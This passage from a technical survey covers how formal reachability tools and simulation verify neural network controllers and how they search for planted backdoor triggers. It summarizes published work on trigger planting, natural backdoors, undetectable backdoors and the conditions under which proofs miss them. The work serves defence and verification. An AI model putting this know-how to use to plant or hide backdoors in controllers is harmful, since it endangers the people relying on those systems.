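JuliaReach verified the quadrotor only for initial positions and velocities within 0.004 of zero, instead of 0.4. This initial set is 100 times narrower in each of six variables, so it has a trillionth of the volume of the full set. CORA covered the full set in 33 seconds, probably because its polynomial zonotopes preserve more of the relationships between variables. Representing the sets more accurately can therefore save more time than processing the cells faster.

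### Control steps and required precision

The horizon's length in seconds matters less than the number of control steps, since each step can add some over-approximation. If each step widens the computed set by an extra 1%, the set grows to 1.6 times its correct width after 50 steps and 145 times after 500. A controller that pulls trajectories together counteracts this growth, but only if the tool can track the contraction closely.

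CartPole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, combines many steps with a strict requirement. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail because of this high frequency. From second 8 to second 10, the cart's position and the pole's angle must stay within 0.001 of zero, although both may start up to 0.1 away. A proof therefore requires a final set 100 times narrower than the initial one in both variables. CORA completed the proof only after its developers reduced the initial range of each of the four variables to 40%, which leaves 2.6% of the volume.

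GoTube, which entered the competition in 2024, avoids accumulating errors by giving up strict proof. According to its developers' description in Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, it encloses the trajectories in a tube that is valid at a chosen confidence level and can handle larger initial sets and longer horizons.

The docking problem is hard to verify, although it has a linear plant and only 40 steps. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its nonlinear requirement, which limits the spacecraft's speed to 0.2 plus 0.002054 times its distance from the target. The initial set also makes verification harder because it almost touches the unsafe set. At the closest starting point, a distance of 99, the speed limit is 0.403 and the highest starting speed is 0.396, so even a tiny over-approximation crosses the limit. JuliaReach verified the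 requirement after its developers halved the range of both velocities, which lowered the highest starting speed to 0.198.

### Training method and network size

The two navigation controllers show how much the difficulty of verification depends on training. Both have two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs and steer the same robot from the same initial set around the same obstacle. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning. The other, robust controller was trained with an algorithm that represented uncertain states as sets and updated the weights using a whole set instead of single points. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard controller, but only 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach used 640 cells for the first and 25 for the second. Someone commissioning a controller would gain far more from this 180-fold difference than from JuliaReach's threefold speedup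 in a year. But a long or inconclusive analysis is no sign of a backdoor, because ordinary training can also produce a controller that is hard to verify.

The network's architecture can also make reachability faster to compute. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) studies linear plants with ReLU controllers structured to combine linear functions through minimums and maximums. The time needed to compute the exact one-step reachable set for these systems grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. The paper's practical algorithm was up to 5,000 times as fast as an existing tool on the same systems, and its bounding boxes had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of the tool's.

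The benchmarks contain little evidence on large networks. In CLIPPER's experiments, the plant's curvature caused most of the harmful over-approximation, so the tool always split states and never neurons. With larger controllers, the network would cause a larger share of it. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) puts the practical limit for set-based proofs at a few hundred neurons, while the motion planners it studies often have millions.

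They avoid this limit by having the large planner propose a path and a small network, with at most 100 neurons, follow it. The analysis treats the path as fixed and covers only the plant and the small network. This works for a drone with 12 state variables and paths hundreds of steps long. Each proof covers one path and a box of starting states around its beginning, so the researchers build a library of verified paths and choose from it during operation. As long as the robot stays within the library and starts in a verified box, a backdoor in the planner could only influence which safe path the robot takes, though that path might be useless.

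### The same benchmarks in discrete time

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 instances from the competition's benchmarks. They report that CLIPPER solved 10, CORA 8, immrax 7 and the other three tools 4 each. In four of the instances the requirement doesn't hold, and "solved" means only that the tool computed a reachable set. CLIPPER proved the requirement for six of the other eight, and CORA for five. The next table covers those eight, with times in seconds, and its last column repeats CORA's competition results for comparison.

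| System | State variables | CLIPPER, discrete time | CORA, discrete time | CORA, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA (cart with a rotating weight) | 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79 | 13 | 8.0 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 865 | 265 | 412 |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 106 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | inconclusive | inconclusive | unknown |
| Cruise control | 6 | 0.5 | 60 | 3.2 |
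| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 | inconclusive | 5.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | inconclusive | inconclusive | 33 |

The two sets of CORA results come from different computers and different models. Using Euler steps for the plant can also change the verdict. Three of the four requirements that fail in discrete time hold in the competition's version. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues rewrote the part that propagates the plant. They also left out CORA options that apply only to continuous time, and checked the remaining settings against each tool's competition scripts.

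They conclude from CORA's failures on attitude control and the airplane that its method doesn't scale with dimension. But CORA verified both attitude control and the quadrotor in the competition, which counts against this explanation. The change of model or settings is at least as likely to have caused the failures. The comparison better supports the narrower claim that CLIPPER was between 3.5 and 1,000 times as fast as the two mixed-integer tools, OVERTVerify and OvertPoly, on every instance those tools could handle.

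### From verdicts to coverage

"Verified" refers to an initial set that may be tiny. In the attitude benchmark, each of the six state variables starts in an interval only 0.01 wide. Suppose an analyst wants to cover every starting state in which all six variables lie between −1 and 1. Each variable's range contains 200 such intervals, so the number of boxes is

(2 / 0.01)^6 = 200^6 = 6.4 × 10^13.

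At CROWN-Reach's 3.2 seconds per box, this would take one server about 6.6 million years. The published proof covers one box, or 1.6 × 10^−14 of the total. If an attacker places a trigger region at random in this range, without knowing which box the analyst will choose, the proof will almost certainly not cover it.

The quadrotor's initial set spans much wider ranges of position and velocity. But the angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero, so the set has zero volume in the 12-dimensional state space, and no finite number of such sets could fill that space.

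A verdict may not hold for nearby starting states either. In the competition's vertical collision avoidance benchmark, an aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and descends towards it. If the pilot always chooses the middle permitted acceleration, the tools prove the encounter safe for a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second and find a violation at 25.5.

### Larger cells

A small gain in precision can save a lot of computation because the number of boxes falls steeply as they get wider. Doubling the width in all six attitude variables reduces the number of boxes by a factor of 64. With boxes 0.1 wide, 64 million would be enough. If each still took 3.2 seconds, 1,000 servers could finish in two and a half days. Nobody has shown that the tools can verify boxes of that size for this controller.

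For the quadrotor, CORA verified a set of starting states 0.8 wide in each of the three position and three velocity variables. Three such sets side by side span the range from −1 to 1, so 3^6 = 729 of them cover that range in all six variables, provided the drone starts level and without rotation. At 33 seconds each, verifying them all would take under seven hours. This estimate assumes that the controller is equally easy to verify everywhere in the range, but a planted fault would make that untrue in at least one place.

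The cells also don't need to be the same size. The tool can split only the undecided ones, as with the bump in the running example, which saves the most work when few regions are difficult. If over-approximation leaves nearly every large cell undecided, the tool ends up with the full number of small cells.

### Invariants

An invariant is a set of states that no trajectory starting in it ever leaves. If it contains the initial set and doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the loop is safe for all time. In the running example, the clean controller maps [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5], so one control step is enough to show that [−1, 1] is an invariant, and the analyst doesn't have to compute a new set for every step. This check fails with the altered controller because 0.8 leads to 3.4. However, [−0.79, 0.79] is still an invariant, so the analyst can prove 79% of the initial set safe for all time and concentrate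 on the rest.

*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery controller, recommends this approach because errors in step-by-step reachability compound and rule out guarantees for unlimited time. One example is the algorithm in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), which trains a controller together with a second network that represents a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that should fall along every trajectory. A solver then tries to prove that the function falls everywhere in a chosen region outside a small ball around the target. If it succeeds, every trajectory that starts in the region stays there and enters the ball in finite time. If it finds a counterexample, training continues.

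With an invariant, the computation no longer depends on the time horizon, but it still depends on the state dimension because the solver must check the condition throughout the region. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up this check with a graphics processor, but reports that the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Undecidability also means that no method can produce such an invariant for every safe loop.

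### Limits on what matters

The count also falls if some variables or states can't affect the outcome. The cruise control benchmark has six state variables: the position, speed and acceleration of each of two cars. But the network receives only three changing quantities (the speed of the car it controls, the distance to the car ahead and their relative speed), so any trigger region must lie in those three dimensions. With 200 intervals per quantity, there are 8 million cells instead of 6.4 × 10^13.

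A proof for the closed loop also has to account for the plant. Here the cars' positions matter only through the distance between them, which leaves five variables. The benchmark starts both accelerations at zero, so only the distance and the two speeds vary at the start. Its initial set spans 21 units of distance and 0.2 units of each speed, so it would take about 400,000 sets of this size to cover distances up to 210 and speeds up to 40. JuliaReach took half a second for one, so the whole range would take a little over two days if every set were equally easy. Some sets would be unsafe under any controller, such as those in which the cars start too close together.

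Physical limits help in the same way, like the speed limits in Bak and Tran's proof, but the analyst has to justify each one.

Even with only two state variables, a large controller can prevent full coverage. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on an emergency braking system whose only state variables are the car's speed and its distance to an obstacle. The controller works from a camera image, which a second network generates from the distance and four random numbers. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) had divided the operating range into 10,000 cells and used 374 hours of GPU time to analyze them. They found neither a proof nor a counterexample for 3,868 cells, despite running 5,000 simulations in each. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these safe, partly with a simple argument that drag alone would stop the car in time. The other 2,752 cells, more than a quarter of the operating range, remain undecided.

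## Combining set computation with simulation

A combined search uses simulation to look for violations and set computation to discard whole cells of starting states that cannot lead to one. Later simulations start only from the remaining cells.

### The procedure on the running example

The basic loop has four steps:

1. Run some simulations from the initial set. If one of them violates the requirement, confirm it and stop.
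2. Compute the reachable set from each cell, and discard the cells whose sets avoid the unsafe set.
3. Run the next simulations from the remaining cells.
4. If these find no violation either, split the remaining cells and go back to step 2.

In the earlier search for the bump, six cuts left one undecided cell, from 0.781 to 0.8125, and six safe cells that make up 98.4% of the initial set. The safe cells do not touch the bump, so the first step takes every state in them to between −0.5 and 0.5, and each later step halves the state again. The proof for these cells therefore holds for any time horizon.

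The violating states fill about 30% of the undecided cell, compared with 0.47% of the initial set. The number of random runs needed for a 95% chance of finding a violation falls from 640 to 159 after two cuts, 39 after four and 9 after six. The bump also affects the robustness value ρ in more than half of the remaining cell, so an optimizer that starts there often has a slope to follow.

With more variables, the number of cells depends on how tight the bounds are. Suppose again that the trigger requires every variable to be near 0.8 at once. If the bounds clear every cell that does not overlap the trigger region, six cuts per variable are enough. Each cut adds one cell, so n variables need 6n + 1 cells. If the bounds clear a cell only once it is 0.031 wide in every variable, the tool must divide each variable into 64 intervals, which gives a full grid of 64^n cells.

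| Variables | Random runs without cuts | Cells, tight bounds | Cells, loose bounds | Random runs in the last cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 7 | 64 | 9 |
| 2 | 140,000 | 13 | 4,096 | 33 |
| 5 | 1.4 trillion | 31 | 1.1 billion | 1,260 |

Real tools fall somewhere in between. A network could implement the joint trigger with one bump per variable and a final neuron that switches on only when all the bumps are high. In a cell that excludes 0.8 for the first variable, the first bump is zero, so no state in the cell can activate the trigger. But CROWN's upper bound on a bump over the whole range of another variable is 108 instead of 3, which is large enough that the tool can't rule out the final neuron switching on. The tool then has to cut the other variables too.

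### Why a simulated violation needs confirmation

A numerical simulator advances in small steps and makes a small error in each. For example, the swings of a frictionless oscillator, d²x/dt² = −x, stay the same size, but forward Euler steps of 0.1 seconds enlarge them by 0.5% per step, so after 10 seconds they are 1.64 times too large. If x starts at rest at 1.5 and the limit is 2, the simulation shows a violation that never happens. Most simulators use more accurate methods, but they can still give a wrong result when a run passes close to the limit.

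A steep trigger magnifies these errors. On the sides of the bump, the ranges of starting states that lead to a violation in two steps are so narrow that an error of 0.00003 can create or hide one.

A validated simulation removes this doubt. The tool encloses the starting state in a small set, propagates that set with reachability analysis, and checks whether the whole set lies in the unsafe set at some moment. If it does, the violation is certain, because the true state is somewhere in the propagated set. In the running example, the tool could start from the interval [0.799, 0.801]. One step later, every state is between 3.09 and 3.41, well past the limit of 2. If only part of the set had crossed the limit, the violation would remain unconfirmed.

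CORA checks a failed simulation in this way, while JuliaReach picks a starting point and computes with sets from the beginning. CROWN-Reach includes a falsifier based on sampling. In the results that Sasaki and colleagues report for the double pendulum, finding a violation took much less time than proving safety. One of the two controllers violates its requirement when all four variables start at their highest value, 1.3. CROWN-Reach found this violation in 1.2 seconds and JuliaReach in 0.4. For the other controller, which has a slightly different requirement, CROWN-Reach took 67 seconds to prove safety using 225 cells, and JuliaReach took 14 minutes using 72.

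CORA's procedure implements only part of the loop, because when a proof is inconclusive it returns "unknown" instead of running new simulations in the undecided cells.

Even a validated counterexample applies only to the equations used to find it. With a continuous controller, immrax found that the single pendulum violates its requirement, but the other three tools proved the pendulum safe with the sampled controller.

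The competition's falsification category uses a weaker check: the organizers simulate each submitted input again. This mainly catches record-keeping mistakes and differences between computers. Khandait and colleagues describe a case where the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO's inputs met this limit, but they were rounded to exactly 61.2 in the export file, so the checker rejected them. A second simulation with the same numerical method would repeat any of that method's errors.

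### Rampo and the paths of a control program

Research on conventional control software has produced a fuller version of the loop. *Rampo* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2024) introduces a tool that searches compiled control code for behavior that makes the plant violate an STL requirement. Control code usually contains if-else branches, and each path through them has a condition on the sensor readings and a formula for the command. The program runs once per control step, so k paths give k^H possible path sequences over H steps, or 59,049 for three paths and ten steps.

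Rampo groups these sequences instead of testing them one by one:

1. It extracts the paths from the code and uses a solver to find the smallest and largest command that each path can produce.
2. It removes the program from the loop and lets S-TaLiRo choose any commands within the combined range of all paths.
3. If S-TaLiRo finds a violation, Rampo works out which path the program would have taken at each step. It searches again with the commands limited to the ranges of those paths, and then with the program itself.
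4. If the search with limited commands fails, Rampo discards that sequence. It then lifts the limits one step at a time, starting from the last step, until a violation reappears.

In a test on a drone that moves only up and down, Rampo found 14 dangerous path sequences in 191 seconds, using 50 calls to S-TaLiRo. Running S-TaLiRo 50 times on the complete loop took 147 seconds and found 9. A second test used plants with 1 to 10 state variables and compared Rampo with a search that divided the starting states into a grid. Rampo found the same number of dangerous sequences 3 to 98 times as fast.

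Step 4 is the weak point because a failed S-TaLiRo search does not prove that a sequence is safe. Rampo can therefore discard a dangerous sequence and miss a violation, as Tsujio and colleagues acknowledge.

### RampoNN: pruning with proofs

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) replaced many of these searches with set computation. The new tool needs a plant model through which it can propagate sets, so it uses a neural network trained on simulation data to predict the next state from the current state and command. The method assumes a known limit on the network's prediction error and enlarges every computed set by that amount, a margin that surrogate-based falsifiers don't include.

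The network's activation functions are Bernstein polynomials. The value of such a polynomial is a weighted average of a few fixed coefficients, with weights that change with the input but are never negative and always add up to 1. The value therefore lies between the smallest and largest coefficients, so the tool can use those two coefficients as bounds without a search.

A second network computes the robustness value. It needs no training, because RampoNN builds it directly from the STL formula using the identity

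min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|) / 2

and a similar one for the maximum. A Bernstein polynomial replaces the absolute value. On the interval from −1 to 1, the version of degree 2 has the coefficients 1, 0 and 1, which gives (1 + z²)/2 in place of |z|. For the values 1.2 and 1.0, the approximate minimum is then 0.84 instead of 1.0. Higher degrees come closer, and RampoNN widens its bounds on ρ to cover the remaining error.

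The two networks together give a lower and an upper bound on ρ for all trajectories that begin with a given series of paths. RampoNN starts with series of length one and sorts them as follows:

- *Safe*: the lower bound is above zero. RampoNN discards the series and all its continuations.
- *Unsafe*: the upper bound is below zero, so every trajectory in the computed set violates the requirement. The set is an over-approximation, so a simulation still has to show that the program can produce one of them.
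- *Uncertain*: the bounds lie on either side of zero. RampoNN adds one more step and bounds each continuation.
- *Unreachable*: no computed state meets the condition for the next path, so RampoNN discards that continuation.

S-TaLiRo then searches the full-length sequences that are still uncertain. With four paths and ten steps there are about a million sequences, and one safe verdict at the first step removes 262,144 of them. Tsujio and colleagues describe the work as linear in the number of steps and polynomial in the number of paths. That holds only if the bounds prune most of the tree. If they prune nothing, RampoNN has to examine all k^H sequences, where k is the number of paths and H the number of steps.

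### The water tank and the engine

Tsujio and colleagues tested RampoNN on two systems, each with a control program that has four paths. The first is a water tank with one state variable, the water level, which must stay at or below 8 for 30 seconds. The program fills the tank when the level is below 7 and drains it when the level is higher. The second is a car engine model with more than ten state variables. The program chooses a throttle formula based on whether the engine speed exceeds 3,300 revolutions per minute and whether the car's speed exceeds 80 miles per hour. At every moment for 30 seconds, either the car's speed must be below 100 or the engine speed must be below 4,300 revolutions per minute.

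They compared four methods over horizons of 2 to 10 steps, with a limit of three hours per run:

- S-TaLiRo alone searched every path sequence separately and ran out of time before finding any violation deep in the tree.
- A version of RampoNN with ReLU networks and α-CROWN bounds left almost every sequence uncertain and also ran out of time without finding a violation.
- Rampo covered the whole tree but found fewer violations than RampoNN.
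- RampoNN found the most violations and was the only one to find the deep ones in the engine model at ten steps.

The reported speed-up is up to 98.27%. If this refers to the reduction in running time, RampoNN was up to 58 times as fast.

The failure of the ReLU version shows how important tight bounds are. For the largest Bernstein model of the engine, the computed set had 20 times the volume of a box around 10 million sampled outputs. For a ReLU network with the same layers, the ratio was 18,700. (The paper's text describes the Bernstein set as only 19% too large, but the volumes it lists give 1,901%.) The smallest Bernstein model of the engine had a set only 2.4 times as large as the box, but it was much less accurate, with a mean squared error about 180 times that of the largest.

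In a final experiment, the researchers used RampoNN to repair the engine's control program. The first version had a single throttle formula, and RampoNN found a violation in 40 seconds. The second added a safety mode above 80 miles per hour, which removed that violation but allowed another when the program switched modes halfway through the run. RampoNN found no violation in the third version after 17 minutes. But the comparison used this same program, and RampoNN did find violations there. Both results can be right only if the experiments used different settings, such as different starting states.

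### From control code to a neural controller

RampoNN analyzes ordinary control code and uses neural networks to model the plant and the requirement. Applying it to a neural controller would require three changes.

The first concerns the paths. In a ReLU network, the counterpart of a path is a combination of neurons that are on and off. The bump's three neurons switch on one after another, so only four combinations occur over the initial set:

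| Neurons on | States | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 to 0.79 | −0.395 to 0.5 |
| First | 0.79 to 0.80 | −0.395 to 2.6 |
| First and second | 0.80 to 0.81 | −0.405 to 2.6 |
| All three | 0.81 to 1 | −0.5 to −0.405 |

Only the two middle rows allow the next state to exceed 2, so RampoNN would search the states between 0.79 and 0.81 directly. A controller with hundreds of neurons can have too many combinations for this approach. The tool would instead have to branch on cells of the controller's input space and bound the commands in each cell with a method such as CROWN.

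Second, the tool would have to preserve how the command depends on the state. RampoNN loses this dependence because it gives each path one fixed range of commands, whatever the state. Linear bounds on the command within each cell would avoid much of this loss.

The third change is to require a plant model that is accurate for the commands a trigger produces. In ordinary operation, the clean controller never gives a command above 0.5, but the bump gives 2.6. A plant model trained only on ordinary runs has no data for a command that large, so an error limit measured on those runs may not hold for it. If the plant's equations are available, the tool can avoid this problem by propagating sets through them directly.

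### Dividing a fixed budget

A cut is worthwhile if the simulations it saves would take longer than the two set computations it requires. In the running example, the first cut saves about 320 random runs, the second 160 and the third 80. If one set computation takes as long as 100 simulations, only the first cut is worthwhile, and the rest of the budget should go to simulation. With five variables and tight bounds, the first cut saves about 700 billion runs, and even the thirtieth saves more than 1,200. Set computation should therefore get a larger share of the budget as the number of variables grows, if it can clear large cells.

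An analyst can check this by testing a few dozen randomly placed cells of different sizes before committing the budget. If only the smallest cells can be proved safe, more set computation won't help much. The billion cells in the table would take about 116 years at 3.4 seconds each, CROWN-Reach's average for the quadrotor. Reducing the problem first would be better, for instance by ruling out impossible states or by searching backwards from the unsafe set for the last few steps, as FABRIC does. Guided simulations can then use the remaining time, but most of the space will stay undecided.

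Simulation is usually the better choice over a longer horizon. The time for one simulation grows in proportion to the number of steps, while computed sets can also become looser with every step. The exception is when the closed loop soon brings its states into an invariant set, which they then never leave. An analyst should therefore compute sets over a short horizon first and check whether they end up inside an invariant set. The analyst can then concentrate the long simulations on the cells whose sets do not end up inside one.

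### Reporting undecided cells

When the budget runs out, the result should list the proved cells, the confirmed counterexamples and the undecided cells separately. Simulations in the undecided cells still provide statistical evidence. Suppose 1,500 random runs from the last cell of the running example had found no violation. With 95% confidence, less than 0.2% of that cell would be dangerous. The cell makes up 1.6% of the initial set, and the rest is proved safe, so the dangerous share of the whole initial set would be below about 0.003%. The same 1,500 runs spread over the whole initial set would only show that this share is below 0.2%.

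In the emergency braking system that Cai, Fan and Bak studied, 2,752 cells remain undecided after 5,000 simulations in each. If the samples were drawn uniformly at random, we can be 95% confident that the dangerous parts of all these cells add up to less than 0.06% of a single cell. This is strong evidence against a common fault, but an attacker could still fit a trigger region into that space.

Set computation can also put an upper bound on how severe a violation could be. CROWN's upper bound on the bump falls from 108 over the whole initial set to 4.5 over the last cell, so no state in that cell can go beyond 4.9 in one step. If damage to the plant began only at 10, this bound would rule out damage within one step from that cell.

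Finally, an operator can use the list of undecided cells to decide when not to rely on the controller. In the running example, a switch could replace the controller with u = −0.5x whenever the state is between 0.781 and 0.8125. The loop would then be safe from every initial state, even if nobody had found the bump.

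## What a counterexample or a proof says about a suspect controller

A confirmed counterexample is reason enough to keep a controller out of service. But it doesn't show that anyone planted the fault, because ordinary training also leaves unsafe regions. Bak and Tran, for example, found collisions in ACAS Xu networks that nobody had tampered with. Intent still matters for what the operator does next, because retraining may be enough for an accidental fault, but sabotage also casts doubt on the supplier's data, simulator and other controllers.

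### Working triggers in clean networks

Most of the evidence on how often clean networks contain trigger-like faults comes from image classifiers. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, tried to prove that networks for reading handwritten digits contain no backdoor. They considered triggers that are stamps of 3 by 3 pixels, placed at the same position in every image, that make the network output a target digit. Real backdoors sometimes fail, so the proof only has to exclude stamps that work on at least a share θ of all images. The method goes through these steps:

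1. Draw K images at random.
2. For each possible position of the stamp, let its nine pixels take any value and compute linear bounds on the network's outputs, much as CROWN does.
3. Derive from these bounds a condition that a successful stamp must meet for each image. If a solver shows that no stamp can meet all K conditions at any position, the batch is safe.
4. If the solver can't exclude a stamp, search for one by numerical optimization and measure its success rate on the full test set.
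5. Draw new batches until a statistical test reaches a conclusion.

If a stamp with success rate θ exists, it works on a whole batch of K inputs with probability of about θ^K or more. For θ = 0.9 and K = 5 this is 59%, so at most 41% of batches could be safe. A much larger share of safe batches is evidence that no such stamp exists. In one example, the test needed 95 batches to conclude that there was no such stamp for target digit 0, and 188 for target digit 2.

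With these settings, the method cleared three of six clean networks for all ten target digits and a fourth for nine. But when Pham and Sun lowered θ to 0.8, the method also found working triggers for two target digits in a small network that they had trained on clean data. They suggest that this happened because of the lower success rate and because a single pattern can often mislead a neural network on most images, which is a known weakness.

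Pham and Sun then trained 45 networks on poisoned data, with a white square in one corner of 20% of the images. The backdoor worked in 33 of them, and the search recovered the exact square in all 33, though it was made easier by keeping only images on which the square worked. The search thus returned a working stamp for both poisoned and clean networks. Pham and Sun could recognize the planted stamps because they knew what they had planted.

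Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 such natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. One natural trigger covered only 0.9% of the image, compared with 4.6% for a planted trigger, and changed the model's answer to the target class for 94% of test images. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round of the TrojAI program had natural backdoors that were hardly distinguishable from planted ones, which caused many false alarms.

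These rates probably don't apply to a controller with only a few sensor readings, because a trigger in an image can alter thousands of pixels. But they show that finding a small, effective trigger doesn't prove sabotage.

### Signs that someone planted a fault

A sharp boundary around the unsafe region is weak evidence that someone planted the behavior. The sudden switch between left and right turns in ACAS Xu was just as sharp, but accidental. An attacker can also give a trigger region smooth edges. The commands inside the region may be slightly better evidence. When the trigger was in view, one robot backdoored by Rathbun and colleagues accelerated and almost never turned. Commands that don't depend on the situation are suspicious, but an ordinary network also produces them when its output has hit its upper limit.

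If the analyst has the weights, the controller's internal structure can be stronger evidence. The robot Trojan is a separate small network that does nothing useful and affects the robot's behavior only near the charging station. A supplier should be able to explain why such a component exists. Younesi and colleagues used a network because an explicit malicious rule in the code would be easier to find. An attacker who retrains the whole controller on poisoned data, as in *Stop-and-Go*, leaves no separate component to find.

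An analyst can look for the source of a fault by retraining the controller from a new random start with the supplier's data and simulator. If the fault disappears, it probably came from chance in the original run or from tampering after training. If it returns, the likely cause is the data, the simulator or the task itself. Both poisoned examples and unintentional gaps in the data can make a fault return, and Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the dataset. Retraining with independent data or an independent simulator narrows down the source further. Someone then has to inspect that source for signs of intent, such as examples that no real plant could have produced.

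Training the suspect network further on clean data is less informative. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, planted backdoors in agents that play two-player games with simulated robots. The trigger is an opponent who briefly stands still, after which the agent plays to lose. Further training on 1,000 normal games weakened the backdoor in three of the four games. In the sumo game, the triggered agent's share of wins rose from 10.9% to 22.5%, compared with 28.1% without the trigger. In another game, the triggered agent's share fell from 9.9% to 5.0%. Training for much longer changed the results by less than one percentage point. The researchers suspect that the trigger appears so rarely in normal games that the agent never unlearns its response. An accidental fault in a rarely visited region would survive for the same reason, so a fault's survival doesn't show whether it was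 planted.

Comparison with clean training runs is the best of these tests, but it takes many runs. If none of 20 clean controllers has the fault, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of clean runs would produce it. Getting this figure below 1% takes about 300 runs. For a fair comparison, the analyst should also search every clean controller as hard as the suspect one and compare the number and severity of all the faults. The analyst found the region by searching the suspect controller, so clean controllers could easily be safe there and have faults elsewhere.

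A clean training run also requires a trustworthy simulator and trustworthy random numbers. Rathbun and colleagues note that a victim of a poisoned simulator has no clean data to compare with, because the environment itself is compromised. Goldwasser and colleagues show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a trainer can prove that they followed the prescribed procedure and still plant a backdoor by manipulating its randomness. A buyer would prevent that manipulation by supplying the random numbers.

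In some networks, comparing weights cannot reliably reveal a backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers. The distributions of backdoored and honest weights differ by at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. If m is much smaller than n, no test of the weights can do much better than guessing, however much computing power it uses. For any input, the backdoor's owner can construct a different one that the network processes almost identically. This could matter for a controller that compresses a camera image. Controllers that read a few state variables usually expand their inputs in the first layer. For example, the robot controller of Younesi and colleagues expands 5 inputs to 128.

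### The conditions attached to a proof

A proof covers one plant model, one initial set, one horizon, one set of possible inputs and one requirement, so the controller can still have a fault that lies outside any of them.

If we move the bump in the running example from 0.8 to 1.2, a loop that starts in [−1, 1] halves the state at every step and never comes near the bump, so a tool can correctly prove it safe for all time. But if an operator starts the plant at 1.2, outside the initial set, the controller commands −0.6 + 3 = 2.4 and the state jumps to 3.6.

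The same controller can also fail from inside the initial set if the plant deviates from its model. If an outside force adds 0.7 to the state during one period, a state of 1 moves to 1.2 instead of 0.5, and the next command sends it past the limit. The clean controller would keep the state within the limit even with such a push at every step, because the state would never exceed 1.4.

*Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes such a backdoor for a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action leads to the possible next states with given probabilities. In the experiment, a robot crosses a 6-by-6 grid with two targets, worth 20 and 2 points, and traps that subtract 10. It normally moves as intended 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. The trigger is a change in these probabilities.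 At each move, the attacker can leave them unchanged, raise the chance of slipping to 30% per side, or remove slipping. An algorithm optimizes the robot's policy and the attacker's choices together, while requiring the policy to keep at least 80% of the best possible score when the trigger is off.

The resulting policy scored 13.49 in normal operation and 1.27 under attack. When the researchers required the policy to be optimal in normal operation, it still scored only 7.67 under attack. Much of the damage therefore comes from the disturbance itself, and the rest comes from how the attacker made the policy vulnerable to it.

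The attacker never makes a previously impossible move possible, so a proof that no sequence of slips, however unlikely, leads into a trap would still hold. The attack would invalidate a proof that the robot rarely hits a trap at the normal slip rate. Many reachability proofs use a plant equation with no disturbance, so they don't cover even a slightly desynchronized motor, one of the examples Wei and colleagues give. An analyst can add a bounded disturbance to the equation, but this makes the computed sets larger and a proof harder to obtain.

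The possible inputs matter too, because a controller responds to its sensor readings. Suppose the moved bump is still at 1.2, the true state is 0.2, and an attacker forges a reading of 1.2. The controller again commands 2.4, and the true state goes to 2.6. No state the loop reaches from [−1, 1] produces that reading, so a proof that feeds the true state to the network doesn't cover it. An analysis that allows for inaccurate state estimates would cover it only if the assumed error were at least 1. The extra flag that Rathbun and colleagues used as a mark is an extreme case, because no plant equation would set it.

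A proof's horizon can end too early when a controller has memory. In three of Wang and colleagues' four games, the opponent shows the trigger at the start, and the agent remembers it after it has ended. Most of the games they sampled lasted 60 to 70 steps, so a proof over 50 steps, a common horizon in the competition, would stop before most of these defeats. An invariant avoids this problem. So does a discrete abstraction, which *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes. It replaces the infinitely many states with finitely many cells and records which cells can follow which, so an analyst can trace every path through the cells with no time limit.

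Finally, the requirement may not cover the harm. One version of the robot Trojan stops the robot just short of its charger. A stationary robot doesn't run into anything, so it satisfies the requirement "never hit an obstacle", and a backward search from all collisions finds nothing. The analyst would need a second requirement, such as that the robot must get within 2 centimeters of the charger no more than a minute after heading there. Younesi and colleagues expect people to mistake the stop for an ordinary malfunction, so analysts might not notice the missing requirement even after the attack.

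### A pendulum that passes and fails

Even without an attacker, a modeling choice can reverse a verdict. In the single pendulum benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a motor moves a pendulum. The pendulum starts at an angle between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. The angle must stay between 0 and 1 from half a second to one second after the start.

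CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the pendulum meets the requirement when the controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds. immrax, which assumes continuous feedback, found a violation in which the pendulum starts at the largest angle and velocity and hasn't reached the permitted range after half a second.

Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different equations. The requirement sets a deadline, so a slightly slower fall in the angle is enough to change the outcome. The sampled verdict applies to a real controller that runs every 0.05 seconds, and an operator who later installs a faster computer and shortens the period needs a new proof. The pendulum results show that faster feedback can be safer, as it was for the original bump at 0.8, or less safe, so neither model is a cautious substitute for the other.

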